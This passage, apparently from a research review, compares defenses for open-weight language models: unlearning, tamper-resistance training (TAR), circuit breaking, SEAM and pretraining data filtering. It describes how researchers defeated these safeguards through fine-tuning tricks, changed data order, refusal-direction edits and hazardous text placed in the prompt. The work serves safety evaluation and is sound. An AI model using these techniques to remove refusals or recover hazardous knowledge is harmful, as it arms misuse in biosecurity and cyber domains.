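In the same discussion, a commenter called the results underwhelming because achieving half of the possible resistance took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. He had hoped for nearly complete resistance at 1%. He also suggested that distilling an RMU model may amount to filtering the data, since RMU in effect detects hazardous text and produces noise on it. An author replied that the method needs far fewer labels than filtering and lets a developer check the behavior before distilling the model. If a developer plans to distill the model anyway, the method adds little compute.

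Distillation removes a capability only to the extent that the teacher's outputs lack it. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the operations to be forgotten and only 62% on those to be retained, compared with 1.3% and 80% for a better method. The model distilled from the RMU teacher also resisted relearning less well.

The evidence that UNDO works is weaker for larger models and hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, UNDO slowed the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B's relearning of biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of attack. But it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. Lee and colleagues attribute these weaker results to distilling on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They ran all the attacks on UNDO themselves.

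*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the researchers on that project, argues that a network does not store an ability in a separate part that can be cut out, because the same weights support many behaviors. Removal that survives a determined attacker would then always take a lot of compute, and the search for a method that takes little may be misguided. In his view, removing an ability requires doing enough damage to the weights, but that damage does not guarantee that the ability is gone.

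### Training a model to answer "No idea"

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report a result that does not fit this view easily. Their method, JensUn, only fine-tunes the original model, and a run takes about 15 minutes on two GPUs. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Under Ren and colleagues' classification, this is suppression, and it resembles refusal training.

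The method differs from similar ones mainly in its loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two sets of predictions, P and Q, are from their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

At the start of training, the model gives a very low probability to the words "No idea". For a target token with a probability of 0.01, the ordinary Kullback–Leibler loss produces a gradient of size 1.98, and the Jensen–Shannon loss one of about 0.05. The retain part of the loss has no gradient yet because the model has not changed, so nothing counterbalances the large early changes made by the ordinary loss, and the model never fully recovers from them. The Jensen–Shannon loss allows longer training without much harm, which explains why the model stays useful but not why the knowledge should be gone.

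Singh and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions, 20 on each of five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed on all 15 paraphrases of the question, both with and without other answered questions before it in the prompt. Before unlearning, the model knew 76 of the 100 answers by this measure. The table shows the share it could still answer after 400 steps of unlearning and after two relearning attacks, neither of which used the forgotten facts.

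| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With only 200 steps of unlearning, JensUn's score after training on the retain set was 23%, so the longer training mattered a great deal.

The researchers then ran a form of the held-out facts test, training the unlearned model on the 40 questions from two topics and testing it on the 60 from the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. They also ran the test within the Salem topic, training the model on 2, 5 or 10 of its questions and testing it on the rest. After 1,000 steps, it answered 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 correctly, respectively.

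If the original model knew the three held-out topics as well as it knew the whole set, it could have answered about 46 of the 60 questions. On that assumption, the attack recovered about a fifth of what unlearning had removed, whereas retraining recovered most of what was lost in Deeb and Roger's experiments. For this model and these facts, relearning some of the answers did not bring back most of the others, contrary to what the wrapper hypothesis predicts.

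Sixty questions allow only a rough estimate. If they are treated as a random sample, 9 correct answers out of 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 26%, and 1 out of 10 with a rate of about 2% to 40%. The score rose by one correct answer between 600 and 1,000 steps, which is too little to show whether it had leveled off when the attack ended. The result also comes from only one of ten possible pairs of topics.

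A stronger attack might also have recovered more, since this attacker had only 40 questions to train on, compared with 628 in Deeb and Roger's experiments. The scoring treats a wrong answer and a refusal alike, so it would miss knowledge the model still refuses to express.

RMU's scores are another reason for caution. Training on the retain set raised its score only from 11% to 23%, whereas RMU models tested on WMDP had regained nearly everything they had lost after training on Wikipedia text. Either Singh and colleagues' attacks were weaker or the facts they used are easier to remove. The second explanation is plausible because they deliberately chose obscure facts, and the original model gave the right answers much lower probabilities than it gave to facts about celebrities. Virology, by contrast, is a large body of connected knowledge that appears in many documents.

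### Defenses tested by rival teams

Singh and colleagues also ran all the attacks on JensUn themselves. But each of the four teams also attacked methods that others had designed. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR, designed to resist fine-tuning, added no resistance to their classifiers. Lee and colleagues tested two methods meant to survive relearning, and both weakened considerably as the attacks grew stronger. Singh and colleagues tested a version of NPO trained to be less sensitive to small weight changes, and relearning raised its score on the forgotten facts from 15% to 58%.

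Such tests are not neutral either, since a team has less reason to find good settings for a competitor's method than for its own. Singh and colleagues say they could not make the modified NPO work on their questions, even after a small search for better settings. Judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's only 10% of the time, so the model was badly damaged before the attack began.

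## A defense applied to both goals

Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance to their image classifiers, but Tamirisa and colleagues had designed it for language models. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for both goals, with some versions meant to lack hazardous knowledge even after an attack and another meant to keep refusing. This is closer to a direct comparison of the two goals than any earlier result.

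### Training against simulated attacks

With TAR, the developer attacks the model over and over during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. The method has five steps:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At intervals during this attack, measure how far the safeguard has failed on examples that the attack did not use.
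4. Measure how much the unattacked model has lost on harmless text.
5. Discard the copy and update the unattacked model's weights to reduce both losses.

Steps 2 to 5 together make one outer step. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps for knowledge and 100 for refusal. The objective has two terms:

loss = λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_retain(θ) = next-token loss on harmless text + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

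θ stands for the published weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attack has succeeded. The second line keeps the model useful by penalizing poor predictions on harmless text x and any drift of the model's activations h from h₀, the activations of a frozen earlier copy. The two λs balance the terms.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of 64 further training steps would take too much computing. Tamirisa and colleagues instead approximate the attack as a fixed shift of the weights. Suppose the attack moves a weight from 2.0 to 1.5, and the loss at 1.5 would fall if the weight were slightly higher. TAR then raises the original weight from 2.0 to, for example, 2.03, assuming that the attacked weight will rise by the same amount.

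When the researchers lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64, each increase stalled the attacker's progress for longer. They settled on 64 steps to limit the amount of computation.

The initial safeguard for knowledge resembles RMU but gives each token in hazardous text its own random target instead of one target for all. By itself, it lowered the biosecurity score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised the score to 61.6% on average. When the researchers skipped this safeguard and ran only the simulated attacks, the model scored 47.3% before a fine-tuning attack and 35.5% after one. The initial safeguard therefore accounts for most of the low starting score, and the simulated attacks account for nearly all of the resistance.

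### A different loss for each goal

For knowledge, an obvious choice of L_TR is the attacker's own training loss with its sign reversed, so that TAR makes the attacker's loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this raised the loss only for the first few steps of the attack, after which it fell quickly. They chose to maximize entropy instead, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions:

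H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A model that gives a wrong token a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each has a high training loss of 4.6 but an entropy of only 0.17. A model that gives each token 0.25 has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four tokens, and its training loss is also 1.39 whichever token is right. Maximizing the attacker's loss therefore favors the first model, which is confidently wrong, while maximizing entropy favors the second, which guesses uniformly. In the experiments, the entropy loss eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

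Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy of its next-token predictions is about 11.8 nats. During a longer test attack on the biosecurity version, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to this maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss did not fall below 7 in 1,000 steps. With an older unlearning method, the same attack recovered the knowledge in fewer than 20 steps.

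TAR maximizes entropy on hazardous text, which pushes the model toward rating all 128,256 tokens as equally likely. This target is more extreme than ignorance, because a model never trained on virology would still predict ordinary English and would usually assign a low probability to a random word fragment in the middle of a sentence. The model may therefore learn to write nonsense on the subject without losing the underlying facts.

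Random text would be a poor substitute for a refusal. The developer wants one particular kind of reply after the attack, so the refusal version uses the DPO preference loss:

L_TR = −log σ(β × [log(p(refusal) / p_ref(refusal)) − log(p(harmful) / p_ref(harmful))])

The attacked copy assigns probability p to each reply, either a refusal or a harmful one, a fixed reference model assigns it p_ref, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 1 and the attacked copy makes the refusal twice as probable as the reference model does and the harmful reply half as probable. The loss is then 0.22. If the refusal is instead half as probable and the harmful reply twice as probable, the loss is 1.61. TAR searches for starting weights from which the model still prefers to refuse after harmful fine-tuning. By the end of training, the model preferred to refuse almost every time throughout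 the simulated attacks.

### Knowledge after attack

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity version in 26 ways and the other two knowledge versions in 24, usually for 500 steps. The table shows WMDP accuracy and the recovered fraction, which is calculated from the averages. The MMLU scores leave out subjects related to the knowledge that TAR was meant to block.

| WMDP subject | Before attack | Average after attack | Recovered fraction | After strongest attack | MMLU, original → TAR |
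|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% | 68% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 28.4% | 27.1% | −7% | 38% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 23.6% | 28.6% | 22% | 36% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The undefended model scored 70.5% on biosecurity. TAR lowered the score to 28.1%, and the attacks raised it to an average of 35.2%, recovering 17% of the loss. For RMU, the average after attack was 64.9%, a recovery of 86%. On average, TAR was far more resistant than RMU, and in chemistry the attacks recovered nothing.

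The biosecurity average combines attacks that failed with attacks that almost completely succeeded. Eighteen of the 26 left accuracy at 30% or below, and four raised it to 60% or more. The strongest reached 68%, a recovered fraction of 94%, using LoRA, which the simulated attacks had not included. The same attack brought RMU to 70%, so TAR's advantage was two points. An attacker can keep the best of the 26 results, so the 68% is a better measure of security than the 35.2% average.

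The attacks that failed mostly resembled those simulated in training, and 20 of the 26 used the same collection of biology text. But new text alone was not enough to defeat the safeguard. Two attacks with hazardous papers absent from TAR's training left accuracy at 24%. Changing the fine-tuning method did more damage than changing the text.

Tamirisa and colleagues also show that they can patch a known weakness. One attack, which combined harmless and hazardous text, had broken earlier versions of TAR. When they added a similar attack to the simulations, accuracy after the original attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is encouraging for defenders, but it means that some of the test attacks had guided the design of the defense. A developer also can't patch a released model against attacks found later.

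General ability fell by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. The size of the loss depends on how heavily the developer weights the tamper-resistance term. Reducing the weight to a quarter raised the biosecurity version's MMLU score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised the score on hazardous questions after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

When TAR kept hazardous accuracy low, the attacked model had usually lost much of its other knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable, because keeping the model useful after an attack is the attacker's problem. But the same loss could hurt honest users whose fine-tuning data happen to contain some of the blocked material. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics texts, which were free of that material, raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous score by only two points.

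### Refusal after attack and circuit breaking

For refusal, the researchers fine-tuned each model in five ways on 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful instructions. They then measured the attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts from HarmBench, a test of how well models resist attempts to bypass their refusals. The MT-Bench conversation scores are from before the attack.

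| Safeguard | Original model | Attack success before | Average after | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |
| Circuit breaking | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 25.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |

Compared with ordinary refusal training, TAR reduced the share of harmful prompts the model answered after fine-tuning by less than nine percentage points. It also lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 1.8 points and more than doubled the number of harmful prompts it answered before any attack. Although the model almost always preferred refusals during the simulated attacks, it complied with most of the prompts after real attacks.

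Tamirisa and colleagues did not measure the undefended score needed to calculate the recovered fraction. If that score were 90%, the attacks would have undone 77% of ordinary refusal training and 55% of TAR. These estimates depend on the assumed score, but TAR's recovered fraction would be well above the 17% for biosecurity at any plausible value.

Circuit breaking had the lowest success rate before fine-tuning and the highest afterward. The version in the table, representation rerouting, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to those of the original model. The training program can measure this with the cosine between the two lists of activations:

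cos(h_new, h_old) = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ × ‖h_old‖)

Suppose the original activations for a harmful token are (3, 4). If the new ones are (6, 8), the cosine between the two is 1, because the activations are larger but point in the same direction. If the new ones are (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and the later layers no longer receive the pattern the original model would have used to produce the rest of the harmful reply. RMU pushes activations toward a target chosen in advance, whereas circuit breaking only requires them to change direction.

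This protects well against prompts, because even if a prompt gets the model to comply, the model's activations on the harmful text no longer work as they did. But the ability to produce that text can still be in the weights, and fine-tuning on harmful replies trains the model to use it again. The comparison with ordinary refusal training is fair, because both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and were tested against the same five attacks. It gives no sign that rerouting the activations made refusal harder to remove. The 12-point difference suggests that rerouting made removal easier, but this is less certain because each average covers only five similar attacks.

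Tamirisa and colleagues suggest combining circuit breaking with TAR, since TAR was weakest before the attack and circuit breaking was strongest there.

### Limits of the comparison

TAR appears to protect knowledge removal much better than refusal, but Tamirisa and colleagues did not design the two experiments as a controlled comparison. The knowledge versions were trained for 750 outer steps and the refusal version for only 100. The tamper-resistance term also had four times the weight of the retain term in the biosecurity version, but only one-tenth of its weight in the refusal version. These weights are not directly comparable because the entropy and preference losses have different scales, but the refusal version probably had much less training against attack.

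The tests differed too. Attacks on the biosecurity version used up to 500 steps of fine-tuning, mostly on text that resembled the simulations. Attacks on the refusal version used ten passes through new data, or roughly 170 to 340 steps depending on the batch size. WMDP accuracy and attack success cannot be compared point for point. General ability was measured by MMLU accuracy in the knowledge tests and by a conversation grade in the refusal tests.

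A fair comparison would give both versions the same amount of training and report how much each attack reversed at an equal loss of general ability. The training objectives would still differ, because one disables prediction on a subject and the other preserves a choice between two replies. Reversing that choice is easier than restoring many separate facts, and the refusal version must stay fluent enough to answer harmless requests. This is some reason to expect a difference even under a fair comparison, though these results can't establish its size.

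### The knowledge version retested

Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) tested the biosecurity models that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. They repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once.

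The original results fell within the range of the repeats, so the earlier tests had captured one outcome from a wide spread. That spread favors the attacker, who can try repeatedly. An attack that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Qi and colleagues then examined why some attacks failed. TAR made the first few fine-tuning updates extremely large, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When the researchers kept these early updates small, the training loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy on hazardous knowledge every time. TAR's protection thus seems to come largely from disrupting the attacker's training, which would also explain why the attacked models lost so much other knowledge.

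To test whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers also fine-tuned the model only on TAR's retain set, which contains material the model was never supposed to forget. Accuracy on the hazardous questions again largely recovered. This text should not have taught the model the answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured only 24% accuracy after fine-tuning on the same kind of text, so their low score resulted from their choice of training settings.

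An attacker could get some of the supposedly removed knowledge from the first released version without changing its weights. The model scored about 25% on WMDP's questions in their usual format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the model's standard chat format and extracted the answers from its full replies.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced this last problem to biology material that had slipped into the retain set, so TAR had preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to block. They trained a second version on cleaned data, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that this version no longer had the weakness.

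Cleaning the data closed one gap in the second version by making the model less able to discuss biology. When Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with nonsense. They also used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure the replies' perplexity, which is how improbable they were as ordinary text. The average was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the contaminated first version and 16.4 for the second.

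The second version lost much more ability on tests other than MMLU. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming, compared with a fall from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU. A multiple-choice test like MMLU requires only a single letter per answer, so it can miss a model's inability to write a coherent solution.

Protecting knowledge also weakened refusals. The model's rate of harmful replies rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on one set of requests and from 22.2% to 32.2% on another. The researchers suggest that training in the new safeguard may have undone some of the model's refusal training.

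In reply, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the order of the training data. They found that their software had replaced their chosen random seeds with a default, so the test attacks had reused data orders from the simulations. After correcting this, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps that Qi and colleagues reported, but consistent resistance for the first 500 steps in nearly all attacks. The averages in the table above come from these corrected tests, with three random orders per attack.

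Their reply limits the claim to about 500 steps. Qi and colleagues ran their stabilized attack for 1,000 steps, so that result alone does not disprove resistance within 500 steps. It does show that the protection depends heavily on the attacker's choice of method, and doubling the number of steps from 500 takes an attacker little extra compute.

Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined claim to the security ratings of safes. One rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similar promise for a model, but would have to name the permitted attacks. If LoRA is among them, TAR fails by its own reported results. Qi and colleagues also criticize averaging over attacks that were mostly small variations on the same procedure, with only two using LoRA, because this gives the most effective method very little weight.

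### Refusal defenses retested

Qi and colleagues did not retest TAR's refusal version, noting that its developers had claimed only a marginal benefit. They tested refusal with RepNoise instead, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers toward random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model treated this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

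Again, changing only the order of the examples overturned the result. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of five attempts made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also restored most of the harmful behavior. The RepNoise paper had described the method as removing harmful information, but the harmless examples could not have put that information back, which suggests that the model still had it.

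Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the refusal version of TAR and a newer defense called SEAM. TAR tries to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, whereas SEAM tries to make it ruin the model. It does this by training the model until two gradients point in opposite directions:

L_SD = cos(gradient of the loss on harmful replies, gradient of the loss on harmless replies)

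Training lowers L_SD toward −1. At −1, a small step that makes harmful replies more probable also makes harmless ones less probable, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model for compliance also reduces its general ability. SEAM's objective has two other terms. One makes harmful replies less probable, and the other keeps refusals probable.

Both defenses are designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead suppressed the refusal direction, an edit that requires no fine-tuning and so does not trigger SEAM's trap. The table shows attack success before and after the edit on three sets of harmful requests. All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

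| Requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but its advantage is hard to measure. A second table in the paper lists rates for TAR of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench after what appears to be the same attack. In a separate experiment, which used BeaverTails requests and a different automatic judge, the rate after the edit was 83% for TAR and 99% for the model with ordinary refusal training.

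The main table also counts an attack as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on a request. When Kuo and colleagues chose one variant in advance, the attack's success rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, barely above TAR's rate without an attack. On AdvBench, the single variant's success rate was 84% for SEAM and 30% for TAR.

The researchers also tried starting the model's reply with a few compliant words. This had much less effect on the 8-billion-parameter models and raised TAR's rate by at most nine points.

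TAR's resistance again came with a large loss of ability. Its MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the original model. Impairment may explain why the edited TAR model failed to give harmful answers to some requests. TamperBench raised the same problem about its low TAR scores.

Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defenses, so these results don't describe the refusal model in the 2025 paper. Their TAR version had 750 outer steps instead of 100, but the simulated attacks were only 4 to 16 steps long instead of 64. In a fine-tuning test with 100 harmful examples among 900 harmless ones, the attack success rate was 76.6% for ordinary refusal training, 73.4% for SEAM and 50.4% for TAR. TAR's 26-point improvement over ordinary refusal training is three times what Tamirisa and colleagues reported for refusal. The additional outer steps may have helped,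 but the attack was also weaker, because only a tenth of its data were harmful. The result supports the suspicion that TAR can protect refusal better than it did with 100 outer steps, but the MMLU score suggests that the additional resistance may come with a large loss of general knowledge.

To defend against the direction edit, Kuo and colleagues simulated it during training, much as ReFAT does. This lowered the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but had no effect on the success of fine-tuning attacks. Combining this defense with TAR lowered the success rates to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. Simulating an attack during training helped mainly against that kind of attack.

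### Steps claimed and steps withstood

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but the published version claims hundreds. This change is consistent with a review by Casper and colleagues, which found a gap across the field between developers' claims and outsiders' tests. The review estimates that the best defenses last only several hundred steps. Researchers from both sides of the dispute co-wrote it, including Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop TAR, and Peter Henderson, who helped retest it.

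Part of the gap comes from the units, because the review gives developers' claims in examples and outsiders' findings in steps. Most of the attacks in the published TAR paper used 64 examples per step. At that rate, 500 steps amount to 32,000 examples, so a developer could report "tens of thousands of examples" and an outsider "several hundred steps" for the same result. Hossain and colleagues restate both sides in steps, which makes the disagreement look larger than it may be.

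Different units can't explain TAR's reduction from 5,000 steps to 500, or the attacks that succeeded within a budget the developers had already tested. Those came from random variation, the choice of training method and errors in the original setup. A step count also doesn't measure resistance to the direction edit, which uses no fine-tuning steps.

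## Hazardous knowledge left out of pretraining

The defenses described so far start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Data filtering removes that material before pretraining, so an attacker should find little to recover. Testing this properly requires pretraining the same model with and without the material, which few research groups can afford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

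The unfiltered model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, contained more scientific papers and more questions with answers. The filtered models had the same design, training settings and number of tokens, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filter.

### Choosing what to leave out

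O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data with a word list and a classifier. The list contains 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from the research papers in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. A program flags every document that contains at least two of them. Looking up words takes almost no compute, so the program can search hundreds of millions of documents. The classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, runs only on the flagged documents, and those it labels harmless go back into the training data.

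The word list tends to remove too much. On a set of labeled documents, it caught 98% of those about the hazardous subjects, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. It flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million web documents, or about 35 million. In another version, the researchers removed a flagged document only if the classifier scored it above 0.5, and the share removed fell to 0.94%. Most of the 35 million flagged documents were therefore probably harmless.

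The main experiments compare a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed everything the word list flagged, including 9.36% of the documents in annealing. The weak filter handled web pages the same way but added the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1% to training compute.

### Questions that resist guessing

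A model can do fairly well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore built two stricter tests. For one, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four options together. A program calculates how probable the model finds each option as an answer, and takes the option with the highest score as the model's choice:

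score(a) = (1/n) × Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁…aᵢ₋₁)

Here a is one of the options, the aᵢ are its tokens and n is the number of tokens. Without the division by n, long answers would tend to score lower because their probability is a product of more factors. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores −0.69, while an answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each scores −0.51. The longer answer is chosen, although its total probability is lower (0.13 compared with 0.25).

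The table shows the results before any attack. Guessing would yield about 25% on either biosecurity test.

| Model | Biosecurity, guessable questions dropped | Biosecurity, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored at about chance when the answer options were hidden. With the options visible, they scored nine or ten points above chance, so they either kept some knowledge or used shortcuts that the screening had missed. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the low scores, because further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model by about two points each. Filtering hardly reduced general ability, apart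 from a loss of 1.7 points on MMLU with the strong filter.

On the full set of biosecurity questions, including the guessable ones, the filtered models scored 40% and 41%. A model that never saw most of the material can apparently score around 40% by using clues in the options. Scores well below that, such as RMU's 31% to 34%, may therefore mean that unlearning has disrupted the model's handling of the subject rather than removed its knowledge, though the models differ too much for an exact comparison.

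### Ten thousand steps of biology text

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues exposed the models to what the filter had withheld by fine-tuning each one on WMDP's biosecurity forget set, 24,453 papers that include the sources of the test questions. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps with 16 passages per step, or about 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA, and averaged the results.

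They also attacked versions of the unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which diverts a model's activations on hazardous text. A small part of the attack brought these versions back to the unfiltered model's score. The filtered models improved more slowly and still scored lower than the unfiltered model at the end.

It is harder to tell how much of the filter's effect survived, because the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) plots the accuracies after attack but does not print them. EleutherAI, one of the organizations behind the study, says in a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance* that a filtered model is tamper-resistant if its WMDP score stays below the baseline after tampering. By this standard, a model would still count as resistant after an attack that undid 90% of the filter's effect. EleutherAI adds that every model's score rose,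 and that nobody should expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

Before the attack, the unfiltered model outscored the weak-filter model by 9.0 points with the options visible and 9.6 with them hidden. Each point that the attack added to the weak-filter model's score therefore reversed about a tenth of the filter's effect. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the full biosecurity test, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72%. Filtering might withhold more knowledge from a model that would otherwise learn that much.

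How much larger the attack was than earlier ones also depends on whether it is measured in steps or examples. O'Brien and colleagues ran 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues had used against TAR, and ten times as many as Qi and colleagues. But the earlier attacks used up to 128 and 64 examples per step, respectively, so they went through as many as 64,000 examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 160,000, at least two and a half times as many.

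### Harmless text and altered activations

When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biosecurity scores did not change. RMU had failed the same kind of test.

This result is better evidence of missing knowledge than a slow response to training on biology papers. If filtering had only suppressed the facts, further training on unrelated text might have restored some of them, as it did with circuit breaking. The result isn't conclusive, because K-FADE also resisted training on Wikipedia text but failed against general biology papers. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used either the forget set or Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on biology papers that don't contain the answers would have been a harder test of whether any of the knowledge remained.

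An attack on the activations worked better than O'Brien and colleagues expected. They searched for changes to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while the model answered the test questions. This raised the filtered models' scores when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that the changes improved the models' general multiple-choice technique and did not restore any biology knowledge. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

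### What the attacker has to supply

Refusal training and most unlearning methods leave hazardous facts in the weights, whereas if the facts are filtered out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to supply them. If no pretraining document states a fact and nothing else in the data reveals it, the weights cannot depend on whether the fact is true. In Deeb and Roger's terms, the mutual information between the weights and the fact is zero without any unlearning.

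In practice, filtering does not keep all hazardous knowledge out of a model. Filters miss some documents, and a model may infer a missing fact from others it did learn. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, citing evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from information scattered across training data. They also note that filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics.

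The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, while pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 chip-hours on the slightly older H100. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the attack would cost around $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 can cheaply run thousands more.

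They expect data to be a greater obstacle than computing. Building WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, about 2,000 times the assumed cost of the computing, so they suggest that good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require help from experts.

This comparison may overstate or understate the cost of an attacker's data. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker does not need, and the forget set consists of published papers that researchers can apply to download. But WMDP covers relatively harmless proxy knowledge, and collecting dangerous information may take more expertise. O'Brien and colleagues did not test how well an attack works with cheaper or poorer data, so the data bottleneck remains a plausible hypothesis.

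Instead of training a filtered model on this knowledge, someone can download Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which contains more of it than the unfiltered model in the study. The need for training data protects the public only if equally capable unfiltered models are hard to get.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

An attacker can supply the missing information in the prompt, without any training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one biology paper from the forget set. The models answered each question once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt.

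The filtered models scored close to chance when they answered from memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about a subject but not the ability to read a scientific text and draw an answer from it. That ability comes from the rest of the pretraining data, and a model without it would be of little use.

Circuit breaking helped even when the prompt contained the answer, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text from any source. Models with circuit breaking did poorly in this setting whether or not their pretraining data had been filtered. Combining circuit breaking with filtering therefore protected against more attacks than either defense did alone.

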